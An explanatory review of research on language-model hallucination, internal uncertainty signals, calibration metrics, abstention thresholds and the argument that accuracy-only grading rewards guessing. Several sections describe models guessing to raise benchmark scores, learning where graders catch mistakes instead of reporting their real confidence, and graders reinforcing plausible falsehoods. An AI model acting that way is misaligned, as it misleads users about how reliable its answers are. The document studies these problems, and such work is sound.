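# Training language models to say when they do not know: internal uncertainty, abstention and stated confidence

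## What it means for a model to know an answer, to decline and to state its confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they write false answers as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these fluent false answers hallucinations. Developers can try to reduce hallucinations by giving a model more knowledge. They can also train it to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or to state its confidence in the answer it gives.

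Declining to answer helps only if something in the model's computation distinguishes the questions it will probably answer correctly from those it will probably get wrong. Several internal signals do this, though imperfectly. It is harder to tell whether training teaches a model to report these signals or to recognize and avoid the mistakes that tend to get caught.

### Four measures of uncertainty for one answer

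In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses (plain "Volvo" also counted). The model answered incorrectly, confusing the bus with a BMW engine also called the B58.

The most direct thing to read off is the answer probability. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole:

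$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

"BMW" scored 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost 0. These scores depend partly on the answer's length and the text before it. Longer answers score lower because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often use the geometric mean over tokens instead. Here, that moves the wrong answer "BMW Group" from below "Volvo" to just above it. The text before the answer matters more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer.

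Agreement across repeated samples needs no access to probabilities. The researcher asks the same question many times with random sampling switched on and counts how often the answers coincide. The simplest version, self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the samples that mean the same thing and then compute

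$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Ten samples with one meaning give 0, and a seven–three split gives 0.61. In their example, a model that gets the same question about the target of the drug Sotorasib several times answers KRAS G12C (correct) on some runs and KRAS G12D on others, which is a fair sign of guesswork. The Volvo question goes the other way. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at the model's own probabilities, so roughly three in four should have read "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" did not turn up once. That is fairly high agreement on a wrong answer.

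A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to predict whether an answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The *Inside-Out* probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW" 0.024, and ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones. Some of the signal is present before the model writes anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicted success from activations at the end of the question. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also reports a strong signal right after the prompt, but the best error detection at the tokens that carry the exact answer. Because researchers supply the right-or-wrong labels, a good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it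 when writing its reply.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Gekhman and colleagues also tried this but dropped it because the numbers performed poorly on their questions. They instead used a related measure, P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had studied in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". For the B58, P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

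No single number represents the model's confidence in this case. BMW has the highest answer probability, Volvo Buses has the highest probe score, and P(True) rates four of the six candidates as likely true. The measures disagree for identifiable reasons. Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model learned in training and repeats every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probability could in principle catch some of these errors, because the model may give its own wording a low probability even when every sample has the same meaning. A model may also spread its answers because the question is ambiguous. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) separates this from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

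### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers compare such measures on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If it is perfect, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. An ECE of zero is perfect. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

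Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives 60% as its confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, the best possible score, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The table compares it with two other invented models that have the same 60 right answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
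| 80% on 50 questions (40 right), 40% on the other 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The last column is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which equals $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term is fixed once the model has chosen its answer, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. Over a set of questions, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The 80/40 model has no calibration error.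 Its uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its resolution lowers the score by 0.04 because it sorts the questions into an easier and a harder half. The model that always reports 60% gets no such reduction.

AUROC and ECE can also disagree in real measurements. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several paragraphs. The model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 but a poor ECE of 0.36, because it usually chooses an answer in its written reasoning and then copies it out with near certainty. A probe on the same model had a much better ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, and giving every answer a confidence of 63% would have scored 0.23, so on those questions the probe was about as useful as knowing the model's average accuracy.

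Bad calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can rescale the scores using a held-out set of questions, and the standard method is temperature scaling. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC or improve discrimination.

How well a measure discriminates also depends on the kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.687 for a classifier on the model's internal state. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports nearly the reverse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, with 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Semantic entropy was at a slight disadvantage in that comparison, because it used five samples instead of ten and, unlike a probe, does not learn from labelled answers. The direction of the result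 still makes sense, because a model that has absorbed a misconception repeats it consistently, which keeps semantic entropy low even though the answer is wrong.

### How a threshold turns confidence into abstention

To turn a confidence score into a rule for declining, someone picks a threshold, and the model answers only when its score is above it. With a threshold of 50%, the 80/40 model answers only its easier half, getting 40 right and 10 wrong. Errors fall from 40 to 10, but users lose 20 right answers. No threshold helps the constant-60% model, since it answers either everything or nothing. The badly calibrated 99/95 model could avoid every error with a threshold of 97%, but would avoid none with a threshold of 50%. Declining well therefore takes discrimination and a sensibly placed threshold, while users who read the score itself also need it to be calibrated.

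When a model decides by itself whether to decline, the comparison happens somewhere in its computation. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe two stages: a confidence signal forms, and a policy then compares it with a threshold. In their statistical model, leaving aside a term for how hard the question is,

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \cdot \text{confidence})$$

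where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which answering and declining are equally likely, $-\beta_0/\beta_C$, and the size of $\beta_C$ measures how sharply the model switches between the two. This matters for anyone reading a hallucination rate. Training can lower the rate by raising the threshold and nothing else. The model then declines more often, and its signal is no better than before.

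A model that declines to answer may still know the answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that when a model answered "unsure", the right answer was often among its highest-ranked tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and in its top five 57.9% of the time. This suggests that models may know some answers they don't give, but having the right answer somewhere among five candidates could also count as not knowing it.

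### Three senses of "know"

In this literature, "the model knows the answer" most often means that the model answers correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, cite many studies that credit a model with a fact if it correctly fills in the blank after "The capital of Germany is". They note that the same model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence is paraphrased. They set out five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and find that research on language models meets them loosely at best. For example, a lucky guess passes a fill-in-the-blank test but fails as knowledge on two of the accounts they discuss, on one because a guess is not a belief and on the other because nothing justifies it.

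"Know" can also mean that the model holds a usable internal signal of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues measure this by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the fraction of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. The Volvo question has two right and four wrong candidates, which makes eight pairs. Answer probability ranks three of them correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. Measured by the probe, the model fully knows who built the bus, but it still answers BMW.

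However, a signal can give good evidence that a model's answer will be wrong without indicating the right answer, and that is enough for abstention. The signal may also not be specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and acknowledged that these models could be learning how hard the question is in general rather than what they themselves know.

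The remaining sense is being able to report the signal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a score for stated confidence mixes whether the model internally registers its uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. A poor score is therefore ambiguous. A model that says it is 95% confident but is wrong half the time may have no useful signal, or it may have one and fail to express it.

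### Two explanations of a falling error rate

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions with an answer key, and its errors fall from 40 in 100 to 10, mostly because it now declines. One explanation, which may be called the tracking explanation, is that the model's reports now follow its internal signal, so it declines when the signal is weak and states high confidence when the signal is strong. The grader explanation is that the model has learned where graders catch mistakes. It has become careful about the kinds of question on which a confident answer used to reduce its reward, but its reports are no more connected to its internal state than before the training.

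The scores defined above cannot distinguish a model that uses an internal signal from one that has memorised a confidence level for each topic. Suppose the easier half of the 80/40 model's questions was about capital cities and the harder half about minor footballers. A model that had memorised two numbers, one per topic, would produce the same row of the table, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.71, and so could a model that used a coarse internal signal on every question.

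Both explanations are plausible in advance. Tracking may be easier to learn than a list of dangerous topics, because the internal signal already exists and, according to *No Answer Needed*, carries over to kinds of question that the probe never saw in training. But the reward does not depend directly on the signal. The grader compares the model's words with an answer key, so the model could learn to rely on any feature that predicts the grade. Reporting the signal can also conflict with matching the answer key. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, its internal signal may be strong even though its answer is wrong, and a faithful report of the signal would then be penalized.

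The two explanations predict different things. If the tracking explanation is right, stated confidence should still follow the internal signal on questions that no grader could have checked, and it should separate right from wrong answers within a single topic, where all the questions look alike. Altering the internal signal should also change the stated confidence. If the grader explanation is right, the gains should shrink or disappear where a grader can't check for errors, and the internal signal should add little to predicting stated confidence once the topic, format and apparent difficulty of a question are known. Both explanations could be true of the same model, which might track its internal signal on trivia and rely on a learned catalogue of question types elsewhere.

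A model's stated confidence can track an internal state that is not about correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) distinguishes a model's estimate that its answer is right from its readiness to stand behind that answer. If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict a later decision to withhold the answer only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. If it expresses readiness to commit, it should predict that decision better than it predicts correctness. In that case, training could tie stated confidence closely to the model's internal state and still leave users with a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

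## Theory: why grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing

A model with a good internal signal of its uncertainty can still score better by ignoring it and guessing if graders count only right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, use this incentive to explain hallucination. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that the resulting base model must produce some false statements if it imitates the text well. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, could remove these false statements, but they argue that it often fails to because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

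"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, as an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### How a base model's errors follow from classification

The objective of pretraining is to match how often each string occurs in the language the training text comes from. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model can't do this without making errors unless it can also distinguish valid strings from invalid ones. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from an error-free training set, but it would then fail to match those frequencies.

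They call this second task Is-It-Valid. Take all plausible strings and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Half of the test examples are valid strings, which turn up as often as they do in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then

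$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. The setup makes the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors, and the paper predicts higher error rates from real text.

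The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which treats accepted errors and rejected valid strings separately. Each error that the classifier accepts has a model probability above $1/|E|$ but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. Now suppose rejected valid strings make up 10% of the test. Valid strings are half of the test, so the rejected ones have 20% of the probability in the training distribution. A model with $\delta = 0$ must also put 20% of its probability on strings at or below the threshold of $1/|E|$. Valid strings can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because each one below the threshold has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. The rest must be on errors.

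For questions and answers, the bound has the same form, except that the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose some people's birthdays never appear in the training text, and the text always answers birthday questions with a date. Each question has 1 right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the birthdays gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the true dates, which make up half of the test. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 0.9973, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 also rounds to 0.9973.

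A classifier may fail because it lacks facts, or because it is a kind of model that cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot tell whether "out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind" if the pronoun that decides this is at the start of the sentence. If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same class. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Some of the errors the bound predicts therefore come from the model's limits rather than missing facts, and a better model would avoid them without being more cautious.

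### The singleton rate

For facts that follow no pattern, the 2025 preprint gives a lower bound on a base model's error rate that could in principle be found by counting. The bound is roughly the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once (singletons) divided by $N$, the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier form of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the preprint extends it to prompts and "I don't know" answers.

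The theorem uses singletons, the facts seen only once, to estimate how much the training data left out. It doesn't assume that the model forgets them. Alan Turing devised the estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The share of a sample that consists of one-off items is roughly the probability that the next draw will be something new. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a naturalist's net are the only ones of their species in the net, the next butterfly caught has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species that isn't there yet. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday examples are one-offs, about a fifth of new questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the data never gave, so the model can only guess at them.

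The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The third term is large for small datasets. With a million training examples it is 0.118, and a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million examples the term shrinks to 0.015 and the guarantee rises to 18%. The theorem also has a ceiling: some calibrated model errs at a rate no higher than the singleton rate, apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow. So for facts of this kind the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

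It is less clear how much real hallucination this explains. The theorem assumes facts whose answers are random and independent of each other, but most facts people ask about are partly predictable. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that works through the preprint's abstract and introduction, expresses doubt that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026), which identifies the weakest condition under which hallucination still follows in Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that in practice researchers can estimate the missing facts and the miscalibration only indirectly.

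### Why the bound covers only calibrated base models

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the lower bound on its error rate cannot be above zero. The $\delta$ term ensures this. In the birthday example, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text. The two totals that $\delta$ compares are then 1 and 0, so $\delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative.

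Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If a model gives the strings above the threshold more total probability than the training distribution does, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss that pretraining minimizes. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. If $\delta$ isn't zero, rescaling can still lower the loss, so they expect any model flexible enough to rescale these probabilities to end up with a small $\delta$.

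Post-training has no such objective. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others). "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It describes a system that looks questions up in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system would never hallucinate, but would be of little use as a chatbot.

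The word "calibrated" in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread. It describes how well the model's probabilities for strings match the training text at a single threshold, not the confidence a model states when a user asks. An assistant can have a large $\delta$ because it no longer guesses like the base model, and still be right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

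### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

The argument about post-training starts from accuracy-only grading, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call such a grader binary. They state in Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best response, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being accepted.

To prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, suppose there are $n$ possible answers apart from abstentions, and the grader accepts at least one of them. The model's probabilities that each answer is acceptable must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of $1/n$ or more. The expected score for giving that answer equals its probability of being right, which is above zero, while an abstention always scores zero. For an unknown birthday, any date scores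 at least as well as a blank, and the most likely date has an expected score of at least 1/365 of a point.

That incentive is very small, since blind guessing on 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain fewer than three points. The incentive is much stronger when a model has a partial idea of the answer. On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, the 80/40 model from the previous section would score 60 out of 100 if it answered everything, but only 40 if it declined the harder half, even though declining would avoid most of its errors.

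Grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing even when a model has access to a search engine, because guessing can still raise its score when the search finds nothing useful. This holds only for questions that have an acceptable answer other than an abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions for which "unknown" is the correct option, so a model gains by choosing it.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that featured in influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, where a model has to repair real software and a wrong repair scores the same as admitting that it couldn't find one. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there,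 the rubric could give an honest "I don't know" a 3 or 4, the score for a reply that does not help the user, and give a fair reply with factual errors a 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gives only false answers and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

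### Confidence targets and behavioural calibration

The preprint's remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for every question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

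which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, a slip that would move the break-even point to 67%.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and it should answer.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t$ = 0) | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
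|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Tests have long penalized wrong answers. *Paper close reading* notes that until 2016 the SAT, the American college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. This penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 20%, so a student who could rule out even one option could expect to gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues add that the target should be stated openly and that mainstream benchmarks should use it, because they think a few separate hallucination tests will have little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing. If the penalty is hidden, no model is best at every setting, because a bold model wins under a mild penalty and a careful one under a harsh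 penalty. If the prompt states the target, a single model could adapt and be best at every setting.

Someone still has to choose $t$. Ideally, the penalty would reflect how much harm a mistake does in a given use, but the authors consider this impractical and accept that the numbers may be somewhat arbitrary. The choice also matters to users. One critic quoted in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* expects people to abandon a chatbot that often declines to answer.

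Behavioural calibration is the preprint's term for following the rule at every target, which means abstaining when the probability of being right is below $t$ and answering when it is above. The preprint's defining sentence reverses this, with "I don't know" for the cases above the target. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, states it correctly. An auditor can check for behavioural calibration without asking the model to state its confidence. A behaviourally calibrated model should be right on between 75% and 90% of the questions that it answers at a target of 75% but declines at 90%.

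This has a close connection with the Brier score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule multiplied by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. Suppose a model answers whenever the target is below some level $q$. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, its score on a question with outcome $y$ is

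$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{y-(q-y)^2}{2}$$

In this expression, only the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome depends on $q$, and that gap is the Brier score for a stated confidence of $q$. Grading abstention at every target is therefore equivalent to grading stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. Other researchers have used such rules directly as training rewards.

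### From what scores reward to what models do

None of this shows that leaderboards cause any particular model to hallucinate. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post accompanying the preprint, says that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark score affects a model only if a developer acts on it, by training on tasks with the same grading or by picking the version that scores highest. The preprint asserts that developers optimize models to do well on tests, which is plausible, but it contains no experiment showing that changing the grading changes a model's behaviour.

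Later work treats whether rewarding answers over abstentions causes hallucination as an open question. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of models that reason in writing, includes "rewards favor answering" as one of five hypotheses. It proposes testing this by assigning different rewards at random, then measuring hallucinations, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

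Some evidence counts against a strong version of the claim. *Paper close reading* reports that when newer models were asked the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they didn't know. DeepSeek's default model made up a date three times in a row, but declined when the prompt offered that option. According to the post, if developers train for benchmark scores, it is unclear why the leading models hallucinate less while their scores keep rising, though the rest of the preprint may explain this. In OpenAI's own post comparing two of its models, the newer one declines to answer far more often and is only slightly less accurate. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given an option to abstain but no stated threshold, behaved as if it needed about 77% confidence to answer, whereas a model that had learned only to maximize accuracy would answer at any level of confidence.

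A few tries at one question are weak evidence, especially when the question had already become well known. Still, developers evidently do train against hallucination even though most benchmarks reward guessing. This is consistent with the weaker claim that accuracy scores can encourage guessing, since other parts of training may discourage it more strongly. But the preprint's claim that only a change to the main benchmarks can solve the problem looks too strong.

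Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, continues text according to statistical association and has no representation of what it knows. It must always produce a next token, so it cannot choose to hold back instead of guessing. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of text is, and rewarding abstention does not enable it to tell when to abstain. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and makes the model abstain when the claim fails. They report that it achieves perfect abstention precision.

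Part of this is compatible with Kalai and colleagues, who also hold that base models must err. The claim that a model cannot tell when to abstain is hard to reconcile with the measurements in the previous section. Whatever token probabilities and activations represent, they predict right answers better than chance on many tasks, which is all an abstention threshold requires. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so a model that has to produce a next token can still decline to answer. The Oracle result shows that a checker which has the facts can block false answers within the area those facts cover, but it doesn't show how much a change of reward would have achieved. The incentive account does not, however, answer Ackermann and Emanuilov's suggestion that a trained abstention may be just another pattern of text that certain contexts trigger, with no connection to what the model knows.

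The remedy, penalizing wrong answers, is easier to test than the diagnosis, because researchers can write a penalty into a prompt and measure the effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and their scores became strongly negative. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide. This could improve scores across models on Humanity's Last Exam, so the stated confidence often contained useful information that the models hadn't used.

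*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other studies with similar results. In one, leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Training has not clearly fixed the problem. A single model trained with the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. These results make it seem less likely that one model could be best at every penalty.

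Terven and colleagues point out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its probability of being right. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with the rule as its reward and found no consistent gains. They had more success with a separate selector, a copy of the model trained to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, they compared the selector with a filter that used the original model's calibrated P(True). With the selector, the system answered 30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong instead of 23.0%. On another question set, NQ-Open, the selector, still calibrated for TriviaQA, did worse than a system that always abstains.

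### A model can follow the rule without an internal signal

The threshold rule does not specify where the probability $p$ comes from. Suppose again that the 80/40 model's easier questions are about capital cities and its harder ones about minor footballers. At a target of 75%, the model scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 if it answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and 40 − 10 × 3 = +10 if it answers only the questions about capitals. A model that decides by topic alone gets those 10 points. It would also pass an audit for behavioural calibration, because it would answer both topics at a target of 30%, only the capitals at 50% and neither at 90%, and its accuracy within each topic would justify each choice.

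OpenAI's post uses an example of this kind to make a different point. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence. Declining is correct and useful to the user, but the small model could do it by recognizing the language, without any signal about the particular answer.

The rule does reward a finer signal if the model has one. Suppose that among the 50 questions about capitals, an internal signal separates 30 that the model is sure to get right from 20 on which it has an even chance. Answering only the 30 scores 30 points, while answering all 50 scores an average of 10. The incentive to use an internal signal therefore depends on how much better it predicts the grade than topic, format and whatever else the model can read off the question. If the topic predicts the grade nearly as well, the model gains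 very little reward by using the signal.

All of this also assumes that the grader recognizes mistakes. *Paper close reading* raises the possibility that human graders and reward models (models that score outputs during training) reinforce plausible falsehoods because they can't spot them, and Kalai and colleagues mention that language models acting as judges sometimes mark wrong answers as right, even in mathematics. Suppose a grader accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Its chance of accepting an answer is $p + (1-p)f$, and answering beats abstaining when that exceeds $t$, or

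$$p > \frac{t-f}{1-f}$$

With a target of 75%, the break-even confidence falls to 69% if the grader misses one error in five, and to 50% if it misses half. If the grader misses three-quarters of errors, the break-even confidence falls to zero, and the scoring rewards guessing just as accuracy-only grading does.

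## Experiments that train models to predict whether they know an answer

To apply the threshold rule, a model needs an estimate of its chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested two ways of getting that estimate from the model itself. P(True) is the model's estimate of the chance that an answer it has already written is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from an extra output that they trained to predict, before the model writes anything, how often it will answer a question correctly. They used base models, which are trained only to imitate text, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

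### P(True): judging an answer the model has written

The researchers had the models rate their own answers on five kinds of task: trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing short programs (HumanEval). Answers that the 52B model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

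The models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones than at estimating the probability that an answer was right. Without worked examples from the same task, the scores were badly calibrated, and the 52B model rated almost every arithmetic answer as more likely true than not. Including twenty such examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least with short answers. If the question is who was the third US president, the model might be shown James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, then asked to judge "James Monroe". The five answers show how far the model's answers agree, which is the same information that self-consistency uses.

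A model can do well on P(True) without any self-knowledge. The task is to judge whether a statement about the world is true, and, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, the model has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the statement. They also had models of different sizes judge each other's answers. Larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier for every model to judge.

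### P(IK): predicting success from the question

Kadavath and colleagues designed P(IK) to ask about the model instead. For each question in TriviaQA they drew 30 answers and marked them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The extra output, or head, produces a number $p$ between 0 and 1 at the last token of the question. If $k$ of the 30 answers are right, the training loss for that question is

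$$L(p) = -k\log p - (30-k)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = k/30$, so training pushes P(IK) towards the share of right answers. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. Unlike a probe, P(IK) training changes the whole model along with the head, so it can create new features as well as read existing ones.

A model can answer a question correctly most of the time without having the relevant knowledge. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picked numbers at random, it would be right about three times in four.

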